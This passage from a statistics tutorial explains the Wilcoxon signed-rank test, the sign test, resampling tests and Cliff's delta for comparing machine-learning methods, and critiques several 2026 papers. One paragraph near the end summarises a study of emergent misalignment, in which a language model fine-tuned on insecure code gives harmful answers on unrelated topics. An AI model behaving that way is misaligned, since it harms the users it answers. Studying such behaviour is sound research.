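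The Walsh averages are the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. Ten differences give 55 Walsh averages, and R⁺ is the number that are positive. Here, 28 average two gains and are positive. The other 27 are negative because they include at least one loss, and every loss is larger in magnitude than any gain. With many units, the test therefore depends on whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive or negative. Positive and negative sums are equally likely when the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two random differences, is zero.

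The median of the Walsh averages, called the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, estimates the pseudomedian and is the natural effect size to report with a Wilcoxon test. It is +0.1 points in the ten-dataset example. For the C4.5 table it is 0.013, between the median gain of 0.008 and the mean gain of 0.0155. The Walsh averages also give a confidence interval. For the C4.5 table, with 14 units and a critical value of 21, the 95% interval runs from the 22nd smallest of the 105 averages to the 22nd largest, or from 0.003 to about 0.028. The interval assumes that the differences are symmetric around some centre, not necessarily zero.

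The three measures can differ when the distribution is skewed. For example, exponentially distributed values with a mean of 1 have a median of 0.693 and a pseudomedian of 0.839. If the differences between two methods are these values minus 1, their mean is zero but their pseudomedian is −0.16. If the differences are these values minus 0.693, their median is zero but their pseudomedian is +0.15. With enough units, the Wilcoxon test will almost surely reject the null hypothesis in both cases, but in favour of opposite methods.

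A distribution can be very lopsided and still have a pseudomedian of zero, so Urbano's description of the test under skew as a test of symmetry is also too simple. *The robusTest package* (2022), which presents software for corrected versions of such tests, notes that without symmetry, the standard test has the wrong error rate as a test of whether the median is zero, and cannot reliably detect asymmetry either.

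### False alarms under skew

Urbano's case against the test concerns information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers score two systems on the same search topics, often 50, and want to know whether their mean scores differ. Urbano simulated differences with a true mean of zero, drew 100,000 samples for each condition and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. When the distribution was symmetric, both tests stayed close to 5% for samples of 50 or more, even with heavy tails or only a few possible values, but their rejection rates diverged when it was skewed.

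Urbano measured skewness in 53,703 pairs of systems from past evaluation campaigns to find realistic amounts of skew. A skewness of 0 means no skew, and larger values mean a longer tail on one side. About half of the pairs had a skewness of at least 0.5, a quarter at least 1 and a tenth at least 1.5. The table gives the false-alarm rates.

| Skewness | t-test, 50 topics | Wilcoxon, 50 topics | t-test, 500 topics | Wilcoxon, 500 topics |
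|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | 14.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

The t-test becomes more accurate with more data, because the average of many differences is approximately normal whatever their individual distribution. But the Wilcoxon test becomes less reliable as a test of the mean difference, because with more data it is more likely to detect a nonzero pseudomedian even when the mean is zero.

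These rejections are false alarms only if the claim is about the mean. A search system that is slightly worse than its rival on most topics and much better on a few can have the same mean score. With enough topics, the Wilcoxon test will reject in the rival's favour. The rival does do better on most topics, but it would be wrong to report that it has the higher average.

This distinction also explains a disagreement between earlier simulations. Urbano and collaborators found that the Wilcoxon test had too many false alarms, while Parapar and colleagues found that it did not and recommended it. As Urbano points out, Parapar and colleagues generated both systems' results from the same model. This made the systems interchangeable and the differences symmetric, so the test's null hypothesis was exactly true.

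Comparisons across datasets usually have fewer units than the 50 topics in Urbano's table, so the inflation should be smaller for the same skew. The t-test is also less dependable with few units. With five units and a skewness of 3, its false-alarm rate was 13.6%. The 14 differences in the C4.5 table have a skewness of about 1.1, mostly because of the large gains on lymphography and rheum. This skew does not undermine the result, because if tuning had no effect on average but occasionally helped a great deal, it would have to do slightly worse on most datasets, and the Wilcoxon test would tend to err in favour of the untuned version.

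*Time for a change* says that strict use of the Wilcoxon test would require testing for symmetry first. It notes that common practice omits this step, and that failing to reject symmetry does not prove it. With a dozen datasets, such a test would seldom detect asymmetry. A researcher will usually learn more by plotting the differences and asking which kind of average the claim refers to.

### The scale of the differences

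A t-test across datasets averages the gains, so it requires a gain of two points to mean the same thing on every dataset. Demšar calls this commensurability and doubts that it holds, since two points may be trivial on one problem and a major improvement on another. The Wilcoxon test requires only what Demšar calls qualitative commensurability, meaning that a larger difference must count for more than a smaller one, but not by any particular amount.

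This is a weaker requirement, but the choice of scale can still determine the result. In the following invented example, a new method does better on six hard datasets and worse on two easy ones. The relative change is the reduction in the error rate divided by the old error rate.

| Old error | New error | Change in points | Rank | Relative change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | +8 | 8 | +16.0% | 6 |
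| 45% | 38% | +7 | 7 | +15.6% | 5 |
| 40% | 34% | +6 | 6 | +15.0% | 4 |
| 35% | 30% | +5 | 5 | +14.3% | 3 |
| 30% | 26% | +4 | 4 | +13.3% | 2 |
| 25% | 22% | +3 | 3 | +12.0% | 1 |
| 5% | 7% | −2 | 2 | −40.0% | 7 |
| 2% | 3% | −1 | 1 | −50.0% | 8 |

The two losses have the lowest ranks when differences are measured in accuracy points, which gives an R⁻ of 3 and a p-value of 0.039. They have the highest ranks when differences are measured as relative change in error, which gives an R⁻ of 15 and a p-value of 0.74. Neither scale is wrong. Points matter more to someone who loses money on each mistake, while relative error may better show how much harder the remaining cases are. A researcher should choose the scale before running the test, because trying both and reporting the smaller p-value would produce more false alarms.

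The sign test avoids the problem, because changing the scale does not change who wins. In this example it gives 0.29 either way.

### Ties, right-or-wrong answers and ratings

The original test assumes continuous scores, which never tie exactly. Demšar advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals because the resulting ties reduce the test's power. Rounding the AUCs in the C4.5 table to two decimals changes six of the 12 nonzero differences to 0.01 and raises the exact p-value from 0.0073 to 0.011.

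Ties are most extreme when answers are scored right or wrong, because the difference between two models on a question can then only be −1, 0 or +1. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone on c, then b + c differences remain after the zeros are dropped. These all have the same size, so they share the rank (b + c + 1)/2. The rank sums therefore depend only on b and c, and the Wilcoxon test is equivalent to the sign test. With the variance calculated from these shared ranks, the z-score simplifies to (b − c)/√(b + c). Its square is McNemar's statistic without the correction that subtracts 1 from |b − c|. The standard variance formula, which assumes no ties, is about a third too large here and makes z about 13% too small.

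Yeh chose the sign test to compare programs that look for grammatical relations. A program either finds a relation or misses it, so the test loses no information by ignoring the sizes of the differences.

Ratings from 1 to 5 fall between the two cases. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a language model answers German questions better when it reasons in German. The model answered 585 questions about a fictional world, using passages retrieved from German books, and a larger model rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the ten Wilcoxon tests between five reasoning settings, between 235 and 273 of the 585 pairs were ties. The remaining differences, more than 300 in each test, could only be 1, 2, 3 or 4 points in size.

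Reasoning in German beat reasoning in French on 182 questions, lost on 138 and tied on 265. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0027 before correction, and a sign test on the same counts gives 0.014. Unconstrained reasoning, which was in English by default, beat reasoning forced into English on 185 questions and lost on 155. The Wilcoxon p-value for this comparison was 0.53, higher than the 0.10 a sign test gives, because the losses tended to be larger than the gains.

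The choice of test depends on whether the sizes of the differences are meaningful. Hauck and colleagues argue that the Wilcoxon test suits such ratings because it uses the direction and relative size of the differences rather than their exact values. But ranking the differences assumes that, on a ten-point scale, the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, relays a caution that this assumption is often unrealistic. In the German experiment, the larger model was instructed to give a 1 whenever an answer seemed to contradict the reference answer. A move from 1 to 3 may therefore mean something different from a move from 3 to 5, but the test gives both the same rank.

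Rating errors matter more for the same reason. When one of the researchers re-rated 50 of the answers, five ratings differed from the model's by two points or more. In four of those five, the model had given a 1 to an answer that the researcher rated 3 or 4. Errors of that size create large differences, which receive high ranks. The sign test is less sensitive to them, so reporting both p-values is an easy precaution.

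With so many ties, how they are handled also matters. Demšar counts ties as support for the null hypothesis and splits them evenly between the two methods before running a sign test. For German against French, that gives 314 wins out of 584, and the p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.069. The gap is still 44 questions, but the calculation treats each tie as though it could have gone either way, which adds random variation that was not there. Dropping ties gives the correct test of whether wins and losses are equally likely. However, it can hide that the two methods usually perform the same, so the effect size should show this.

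Splitting ties matters in the C4.5 table as well. Demšar gives one of the two ties to the tuned version, counts 11 wins out of 14 and uses a table of critical values to conclude that the difference is significant. The normal approximation also gives a significant result, but the exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057.

### The t-test, the sign test and resampling

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, and one extreme value can increase both. If the gain on lymphography in the C4.5 table had been 0.300 instead of 0.063, the average gain would have doubled, but the standard error would have almost quadrupled. The t-test's p-value would have risen from 0.014 to about 0.15, making the tuned version's advantage insignificant even though its results had improved. The Wilcoxon p-value would have stayed at 0.0073, since the gain on lymphography already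 has the highest rank.

If the differences are normally distributed, the t-test has the most power. To match it in large samples, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more units and the sign test about 57% more. The sign test makes the fewest assumptions, requiring independent units and a clear winner on each. Its null hypothesis is only that wins and losses are equally likely. Without ties, this means that the median difference is zero, so the sign test is the valid test of the median when the differences are skewed.

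A permutation test flips the signs of the differences in every possible way, as the Wilcoxon test does, but uses their actual sizes instead of ranks. Its statistic can be the average difference. In the C4.5 table, the losses add up to 0.013, and 15 of the 4,096 sign patterns have losses totaling 0.013 or less. Doubling for the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0073, which happens to equal the exact Wilcoxon result. The p-value would be the same if the gain on lymphography were 0.300.

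For small samples, this test needs the same symmetry assumption as the Wilcoxon test. For large samples, it behaves much like a t-test and remains a sound test of the mean under skew, because the variance of the total under random sign flips is the sum of the squared differences, which is close to the total's true variance whenever the mean is zero. The test also assumes that differences on different units are comparable enough to average.

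Permutation tests can also handle scores such as precision. The Wilcoxon test ranks a paired difference for each item, but precision has none because two programs give different numbers of answers. Yeh's randomization test is an example of a permutation test that handles such scores. Yeh tried every possibility when there were 20 or fewer answers to reassign, and used random reassignments when there were more.

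A bootstrap test draws N units at random from the original N, with replacement, rather than flipping signs. Some units may appear more than once and others not at all. The test then recalculates the average difference, and after thousands of repetitions, the spread of these averages gives a confidence interval for the mean. To obtain a p-value, the researcher subtracts the observed average from every difference before resampling, which makes the null hypothesis true in the data being resampled. The method doesn't assume symmetry, but it does assume that the sample represents the population well, which ten datasets may not. Urbano reports that both kinds of resampling test have generally kept false alarms near the intended rate in simulations of search systems. Nobody had yet tested them under the graded amounts of skew that Urbano applied to the Wilcoxon test.

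### Demšar's experiment

To compare the tests, Demšar measured the accuracy of seven learning programs on 40 real datasets from the UCI repository, using ten-fold cross-validation. The programs were three versions of C4.5, another decision-tree learner, two versions of naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each input as though the inputs were independent) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each pair of programs, he then simulated 1,000 studies, each comparing the two programs on ten of the datasets.

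Demšar drew datasets at random, each with a probability proportional to 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏᵈ), where d was the first program's lead on that dataset. When k was zero, every dataset was equally likely to be chosen, and larger values of k favoured datasets that suited the first program. He compared this with a researcher choosing problems that a new method is meant to be good at. The weighting let him vary the size of the difference between the programs without using artificial data.

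With k set to 15, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test for all 21 pairs of programs. Averaged over the pairs, it rejected in 63% of the draws, compared with 36% for the t-test and 31% for the sign test. For C4.5 with and without tuning of m, the Wilcoxon test rejected in 521 of 1,000 draws, the t-test in 154 and the sign test in 157. A t-test on relative differences was slightly weaker than the ordinary t-test. Demšar concluded that the t-test's assumptions fail in comparisons across datasets, since it should otherwise have been more powerful than the Wilcoxon test. He recommended the Wilcoxon test unless there are many datasets or good reason to expect normally distributed differences, and he judged the sign test too weak to be generally useful.

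Demšar's experiment measures how often each test rejects, not how often it is right to reject. Urbano's simulations showed that skew can make the Wilcoxon test reject when the means are equal, and Demšar's counts don't distinguish these rejections from detections of real differences in the mean. The draws also overlap heavily because they all come from the same 40 datasets, so the 1,000 results show how the tests behave on this collection, not on 1,000 new ones.

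Demšar acknowledged the first limitation and called it "pointless" to ask which test is most likely to be correct. The tests assume different kinds of commensurability and compare programs in different respects, so whether two programs really differ depends partly on the test chosen. In the ten-dataset example with three large losses, the old method is better on average and the new one is better on most datasets, and no experiment could settle which of these is the true difference. Demšar also objected to simulations with artificial data. Theory already predicts that the t-test will fail on small samples that are far from normal. The open question was whether real results are normal enough, which artificial data cannot show.

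The same experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of datasets. In the comparison of tuned and untuned C4.5, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis in about half of the draws, so two researchers who each picked ten datasets would have reached the same conclusion only about half the time. With the t-test, they would have agreed in 74% of cases, but only because it usually failed to reject. Demšar advised using as many suitable datasets as possible.

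### When the test fits

The Wilcoxon test suits comparisons of two methods on roughly ten to 30 independent datasets, when a few large differences would distort an average and the differences can be ranked by size. The test requires independent units, so it isn't valid on the folds of a single cross-validation, where *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* found elevated false-positive rates. A two-sided result at the 0.05 level requires at least six nonzero differences, and in practice more, because with six, even one loss by the smallest margin raises the p-value to 0.0625. The scores should have enough decimals that ties are rare.

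The differences should also look roughly symmetric, unless the claim is about the pseudomedian rather than the average. If the claim is about the average and there are hundreds of units, such as test questions scored on a common scale, the t-test or a permutation test of the mean is a better choice. If the sizes of the differences have no reliable order, the sign test is a better choice. When the Wilcoxon test fits, a paper should report the p-value with the Hodges–Lehmann estimate and say how zeros were treated. If there are few units, the p-value should come from the exact distribution.

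## Cliff's delta and effect sizes for paired results

The Wilcoxon test's p-value does not measure how large a difference is, so many researchers also report Cliff's delta, which the psychologist Norman Cliff introduced in 1993. Its standard form compares two independent groups, but two methods' scores on the same datasets are paired. Papers that use both the test and Cliff's delta therefore often apply a paired test and an unpaired effect size to the same data, and the results can seem to contradict each other.

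### Counting wins between two groups

Take one group of n₁ values and another of n₂, and compare every value in the first with every value in the second. This makes n₁n₂ cross-pairs. Cliff's delta is

δ = [#(x > y) − #(x < y)] / (n₁n₂),

where # counts the cross-pairs in which the first group's value x is higher or lower than the second group's value y. It is 1 if every x exceeds every y, −1 if every x is below every y, and 0 if wins and losses balance.

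Suppose a researcher trains a new method five times and an old one four times on the same task, with unrelated seeds. The row and column labels of this invented dominance matrix are accuracies in percent, and each cell shows whether the new method's run beat the old one's.

| New \ Old | 81.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **81.7** | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **82.4** | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
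| **82.8** | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **83.3** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **83.6** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The new method wins 14 cross-pairs, loses five and ties one, so δ is 9/20, or 0.45.

The same counts underlie the Mann–Whitney test, the rank test for two independent groups. Its statistic U is the number of cross-pairs that the first group wins, with half a point for each tie, which is 14.5 here. Dividing U by the number of cross-pairs gives Vargha and Delaney's A, which is 14.5/20, or 0.725. A is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the new method beats a randomly chosen run of the old one, if a coin toss settles ties. (The AUC in the C4.5 table is the same quantity, with positive and negative examples as the two groups.) Since A adds half the ties to the wins,

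δ = 2A − 1 = 2U/(n₁n₂) − 1.

*rd-spiral* (2025), which describes a software library for simulating reaction and diffusion, gives the second formula only for data without ties. The formula also holds for data with ties if each tie counts as half a win.

The link to U also shows how many runs a given δ needs to reach significance. Without a correction for ties, the z-score of the Mann–Whitney test is

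z = δ × √[3n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂ + 1)].

For the nine runs above, z is 0.45 × 2.45, or 1.10, which is well below 1.96. A δ of 0.45 would be significant with about 14 runs of each method. With three runs of each, even δ = 1 is not significant at the 5% level, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

A confidence interval for δ shows this uncertainty. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, compared teachers' ratings of 30 pupils at one school and 25 at another, and found a δ of 0.12 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.39. The bootstrap is a common way to get such an interval, but it fails when every value in one group is higher than every value in the other, because every resample then also gives a δ of 1. For that case, the documentation of the R package *orddom*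 gives an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of (n − t²)/(n + t²), where n is the size of the smaller group and t is the critical value. With five runs of each method and a t of 1.96, the interval is 0.13 to 1.

### Groups that have no natural pairs

The clearest use of Cliff's delta in machine learning is to compare independent training runs on one task. The other use is to compare two unrelated groups of items. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, asked whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" make people disagree more about whether one sentence follows from another. The data held 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The second sentence contained at least one word from a fixed list of such terms in 555 pairs and none in the other 2,558. No item in one group has a partner in the other, so each item has to be compared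 with every item in the other group.

Disagreement was higher in the group with trigger words. With the trigger-free group first, δ was −0.284 (interval −0.332 to −0.235). This makes A about 0.36, so a random trigger-free item had more disagreement than a random item with a trigger word about 36% of the time.

Cliff's δ can reflect something other than the variable of interest. Choi's items came from two collections, one of which had less disagreement overall and few trigger words. For the largest type of trigger, δ was −0.271 over both collections but −0.110 within the collection with more disagreement, so part of the pooled value came from the mix of sources.

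### What happens to the C4.5 table

The 14 tuned and 14 untuned AUCs form 196 cross-pairs. The tuned AUC is higher in 107 of them, lower in 86 and equal in three, so δ is 21/196, or 0.11. Most papers would label this "negligible", although the Wilcoxon test on the same 28 numbers rejects the null hypothesis.

Both calculations are correct, but only 14 of the 196 cross-pairs compare the two versions on the same dataset. The other 182 compare them on different datasets. For example, tuned C4.5 on mushroom (1.000) beats untuned C4.5 on lung cancer (0.583) only because mushroom is an easier dataset. Nearly every such win has a matching loss, in this case untuned C4.5 on mushroom against tuned C4.5 on lung cancer, so these comparisons largely cancel out.

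Cliff himself separated the two kinds of comparison for paired data, and *orddom* reports both. The within-pair part is (10 − 2)/14, or 0.57. The between-pair part, over the 182 mismatched comparisons, is 13/182, or 0.07. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two,

δ = (1/n) × within + (1 − 1/n) × between,

and with 14 datasets the matched comparisons have a weight of only one fourteenth.

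The mismatched comparisons give little information about tuning because AUC varies far more between datasets than between methods. The standard deviation across datasets is 0.16 for the untuned AUCs and 0.02 for the paired differences. If a third version of C4.5 scored exactly 0.01 below the untuned version on all 14 datasets, it would clearly be worse, but δ between them would be only 20/196, or 0.10. It would have to score about 0.16 lower on every dataset, roughly the difference between a good model and a poor one, before δ passed the usual threshold for a large effect.

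In the extreme case, a method wins on every dataset by less than the gap between its scores on any two datasets. The comparisons between different datasets then cancel, and δ equals 1/n, which is 0.20 with five datasets, 0.07 with 14 and 0.01 with 100. δ therefore shrinks as the evidence for a consistent advantage grows, the opposite of what a reader would expect.

### Measures that keep the pairs

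The within-pair part can be used on its own as a measure called paired dominance, which is the share of units on which one method wins minus the share on which it loses. Mangiafico, in *Dominance statistic for two-sample paired data*, describes it as an effect size for the paired sign test, since both depend only on which method wins on each unit. For the C4.5 table, it is 8/14, or 0.57.

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation goes with the Wilcoxon test. It is the rank sum of the gains minus the rank sum of the losses, divided by the total rank sum, which gives (93 − 12)/105, or 0.77. Counting the signs of the 105 Walsh averages of the C4.5 differences gives the same value, since 91 are positive, ten are negative and four are zero, and (91 − 10)/105 is also 0.77. The correlation is higher than paired dominance because the two losses were among the smaller differences.

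| Measure | C4.5 table | Tied datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff's delta, all cross-pairs | 21/196 = 0.11 | – |
| Paired dominance | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation | 81/105 = 0.77 | 65/78 = 0.83 |

Leaving out the ties raises both paired measures, so a paper should state how it handled them. Fiel Peres passes on Grissom and Kim's advice to report the result with and without ties. A paper that gives only one result should keep the ties in the denominator, because a tie is evidence that the choice of method made no difference on that unit. In the experiment on answering German questions, reasoning in German and reasoning in French tied on 265 of 585 questions, and paired dominance is 0.08 with the ties and 0.14 without them. The first figure better describes how seldom the language of reasoning mattered.

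Paired dominance, like the sign test, does not depend on the scale of the scores, but the rank-biserial correlation can change a great deal with it. In the invented table of eight datasets, with six gains and two losses, paired dominance is 0.50 whether the differences are measured in points or as relative changes in error. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.83 for points and 0.17 for relative changes.

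Some papers instead report r, the z-score of the Wilcoxon test divided by the square root of N, the number of pairs. For the C4.5 table, r is 2.54/√14, or 0.68. Fiel Peres gives the range of r as −1 to 1, but r cannot reach −1 or 1 with more than one pair. If every difference is a gain, r equals √[1.5(N + 1)/(2N + 1)], which is 0.88 for 14 pairs and approaches 0.87 as N grows. The rank-biserial correlation reaches 1 in that case and is easier to interpret.

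Both paired measures are imprecise in small score tables. For the paired dominance of 0.57, the interval that *orddom* takes from Feng and Cliff runs from about 0.04 to 0.85, or from a trivial tendency to near-total dominance. Mangiafico warns that bootstrap intervals for this statistic may be unreliable when the sample is small or the value is close to 1 or −1.

The available software makes it easy to pick the wrong measure. The function described in R Documentation's *Cliff's Delta effect size for ordinal variables* has no option for paired data. Given the two columns of the C4.5 table, it returns the cross-pair figure with the label "negligible". The package described in R Documentation's *Dominance Effect Sizes for Rank Based Differences* has a paired option for the rank-biserial correlation but not for Cliff's delta.

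### The case for ignoring the pairs

Meissel and Yao recommend the cross-pair δ even for paired data, and they define the alternative in a footnote. They write about education, where a typical study tests the same pupils before and after a course. They argue that researchers should measure the effect of the course by how far the whole distribution of scores has shifted. In their worked example, the scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 at the first test and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 at the second. Comparing every second-test score with every first-test score gives 30 cross-pairs. The second-test score is higher in 12 more pairs than it is lower, so δ is 12/30, or 0.40. The calculation does not require the same number of pupils at each test.

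They accept that matching pupils makes an estimate more reliable, but they don't think this justifies reporting a larger effect unless the research question calls for it. Matched comparisons tend to give larger effect sizes, so in a review that combines matched and unmatched studies, a difference in design could look like a difference in how well the courses worked.

The size of the discrepancy can be calculated for normally distributed scores. If the scores under two methods have the same standard deviation, means that differ by d standard deviations, and correlation r between scores on the same unit, the between-pair figure is 2Φ(d/√2) − 1 and paired dominance is 2Φ(d/√[2(1 − r)]) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the C4.5 table, d is about 0.1 and r about 0.99, which gives a between-pair figure of 0.06 and a paired dominance of 0.52. Both use the same gain in AUC,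 but paired dominance divides it by a standard deviation a tenth as large.

This reasoning assumes that the spread between units is a meaningful yardstick. In a school it often is, because the pupils took the same test and are the population the course is for, so a gain that moves a typical pupil past many classmates is large in a sense that teachers understand. The spread between benchmark datasets mostly reflects differences in difficulty. An AUC of 0.78 may be excellent on lymphography and very poor on mushroom, and no user has to choose between tuned C4.5 on one and untuned C4.5 on the other. The spread also depends on which datasets the researchers picked. Adding a few very easy and very hard ones would lower δ without any change in either method.

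The argument carries over better when the units share a scale and come from a real population. Suppose two models predict the waiting time of the same 500 patients. It is reasonable to ask whether a one-minute improvement is large compared with the usual spread in errors, and the cross-pair δ gives a rough answer.

Meissel and Yao's warning about inflated effects also applies to benchmarks. Tuning gave a rank-biserial correlation of 0.77, but the median gain was 0.008. The correlation measures how consistent the gain was, so a reader who takes it as the size of the gain will overestimate the improvement.

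### Where 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 come from

Papers usually call δ negligible below 0.147, small below 0.33, medium below 0.474 and large otherwise. The first of the two R functions prints these labels by default. Its documentation cites a 2006 paper on analysing student surveys, which Romano, Kromrey, Coraggio and Skowronek presented at a meeting of the Florida Association of Institutional Research. The same thresholds are now used in comparisons of algorithms, although these have little in common with student surveys.

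They are a translation of an older scale. Jacob Cohen had proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large values of d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. He also described each d by how little two normal curves overlap when their centres are d standard deviations apart. The area under both curves is 2[1 − Φ(d/2)]. The area under at least one of them is 2Φ(d/2). Cohen's U₁ is the share of this combined area that the curves do not have in common:

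U₁ = [2Φ(d/2) − 1] / Φ(d/2).

For Cohen's three values of d, U₁ is 0.148, 0.330 and 0.474. These match the familiar thresholds for δ, except that the first is usually given as 0.147. Meissel and Yao treat δ as a degree of non-overlap and look up the d with the same non-overlap, a step they call a "bridge".

The trouble with the bridge is that δ and U₁ are different quantities. The difference between two independent normal values with means d apart has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the first value is higher with probability Φ(d/√2). It follows that

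δ = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1.

This gives 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, which match the thresholds that Fiel Peres attributes to Vargha and Delaney. The equivalent values of A are 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

| Cohen's d | U₁ | δ for normal data | A for normal data | d at which δ reaches U₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

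As the last column shows, the popular thresholds are stricter than Cohen's scale. A "large" δ needs a d of 0.90, not 0.80.

If scores are not normally distributed, δ does not measure their overlap. Suppose one method scores 84, 85 and 86 in three runs, and another scores 70, 71, 95 and 96 in four. Each wins six of the 12 cross-pairs, so δ is 0. Meissel and Yao write that a δ of 0 means complete overlap, but these two sets of scores do not overlap anywhere. The second method's scores are plausible for a method whose training sometimes fails.

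The choice of scale can change the label. The δ of 0.45 in the example with nine training runs is medium by Romano's thresholds and large by Vargha and Delaney's. Choi's δ of −0.284 is small by Romano's thresholds and medium by Vargha and Delaney's. A threshold also affected Choi's conclusion. A program had sorted the sentences, and a check by hand suggested that up to 16% of those it put in the trigger-word group might not belong there. In the worst case, reassigning 14% of them was enough to bring |δ| below 0.147, so Choi described the size of the effect as uncertain. It would have taken more errors to bring |δ| below a threshold of 0.11.

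Neither set of thresholds has any basis for paired measures, although Fiel Peres lists Vargha and Delaney's as an option for the rank-biserial correlation. If the differences are normal with a mean of d_z standard deviations, paired dominance is 2Φ(d_z) − 1. Taking d_z of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large gives thresholds of 0.16, 0.38 and 0.58. The paired dominance of 0.57 in the C4.5 table is then just below large, but it is large by Romano's thresholds. It is simplest to report the counts (ten wins, two losses and two ties) without a size label.

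### Four papers from 2026

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, used the paired version but called it Cliff's delta. Running an AI agent on a full set of programming tasks is expensive, so they looked for ways to predict its overall success rate from a few tasks. They drew 1,000 overlapping test suites from 500 tasks and measured each selection method's error on every suite. One method had a lower error than random selection on all 1,000 suites, and they reported a δ of 1.000. Counting wins within each suite fits this design, but the effect-size thresholds they cite, 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474, come from the unpaired case.

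Their results show that a count of wins is a poor measure of the size of a difference. When the subset held 10% of the tasks, their preferred method had a mean error 11.4% lower than the best simple baseline, and δ was 0.492, or "large". At 30%, another of their methods had a mean error 11.4% higher than the baseline, and δ was −0.176, or "small". The second method must have lost by wide margins on some suites and won narrowly on many others. In a third comparison, mean error rose by 5.9% and the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis, but δ was −0.024. Ayyad and colleagues treat a negligible δ as no difference whatever the p-value, so they would disregard this increase.

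They adopted that rule because the suites share tasks, which makes the p-values too small. They are right that shared tasks do not inflate the expected value of δ, but the overlap does make the estimate of δ less certain than 1,000 suites suggest. Relying on δ without an interval hides that uncertainty.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* explicitly combines a paired test with the cross-pair δ. It measured how techniques for handling rare classes affect the accuracy of a model's predicted probabilities. Creating artificial examples of the rare class raised the average calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies, from 0.052 to 0.061, and the error rose on all five datasets. Paired dominance is therefore 1 if each dataset counts as one unit, but the paper reports a δ of 0.27 over all cross-pairs and describes the increase as small.

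A footnote calls the cross-pair version conservative because it can understate consistent effects. Understating an effect is conservative when a paper claims a benefit, but this δ measures a harm, so understating it supports the conclusion that the harm is small. The rise of 0.009 is better evidence for that conclusion, especially as discarding examples of the common class raised the error by 0.134. The drop in AUC that the paper calls negligible is also better judged by its size, from 0.850 to 0.848. Its δ of −0.07 is less informative, because the datasets differ so much that almost any slight change would give a δ close to zero.

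One of the paper's values for Cliff's delta is probably a raw difference in calibration error. On the dataset with the rarest class, discarding examples raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, and the paper gives a δ of 0.39. An increase that large would leave almost no overlap between the two sets of runs, so δ should be near 1. The raw difference is 0.387, which rounds to 0.39.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. One experiment measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards such answers on 75 groups of prompts, comparing insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The push was stronger for the insecure version in 69% of the groups, and the two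 sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.99. Nadaf reports a Cliff's delta of 0.075.

According to an appendix, paired designs use the paired form, but 0.075 cannot be paired dominance. If 69% of the groups are wins, at most 31% are losses, so paired dominance must be at least 0.38. The reported value looks like the cross-pair δ, which a correlation of 0.99 would push towards zero, as in the C4.5 table. Nadaf describes the effect as consistent rather than large. Paired dominance shows the consistency, and the cross-pair δ shows that the shift is small beside the variation between prompts. A reader who took 0.075 for the paired form would conclude that there was almost no effect.

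*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares ways of labelling data for programs that predict security flaws in code. It uses the Wilcoxon test on matched settings, along with a δ that it defines as dominance between two distributions. That wording describes the unpaired measure, so it is unclear whether the δ takes the pairing into account. Giving the formula or the number of comparisons behind δ would make this clear.

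### The difference in the metric's own units

Of these measures, only the rank-biserial correlation reflects the size of the differences at all, and it uses only their order. A method that raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on every dataset has a paired dominance and a rank-biserial correlation of 1, the same as one that raises it by 20 points.

These effect sizes can also favour the method that is worse on average. In the invented example with seven small gains and three large losses, paired dominance is 0.40 and the rank-biserial correlation is 1/55 (about 0.02), both in favour of the new method. But the new method is 1.52 points worse on average, which matters most to someone who will run it on many similar problems.

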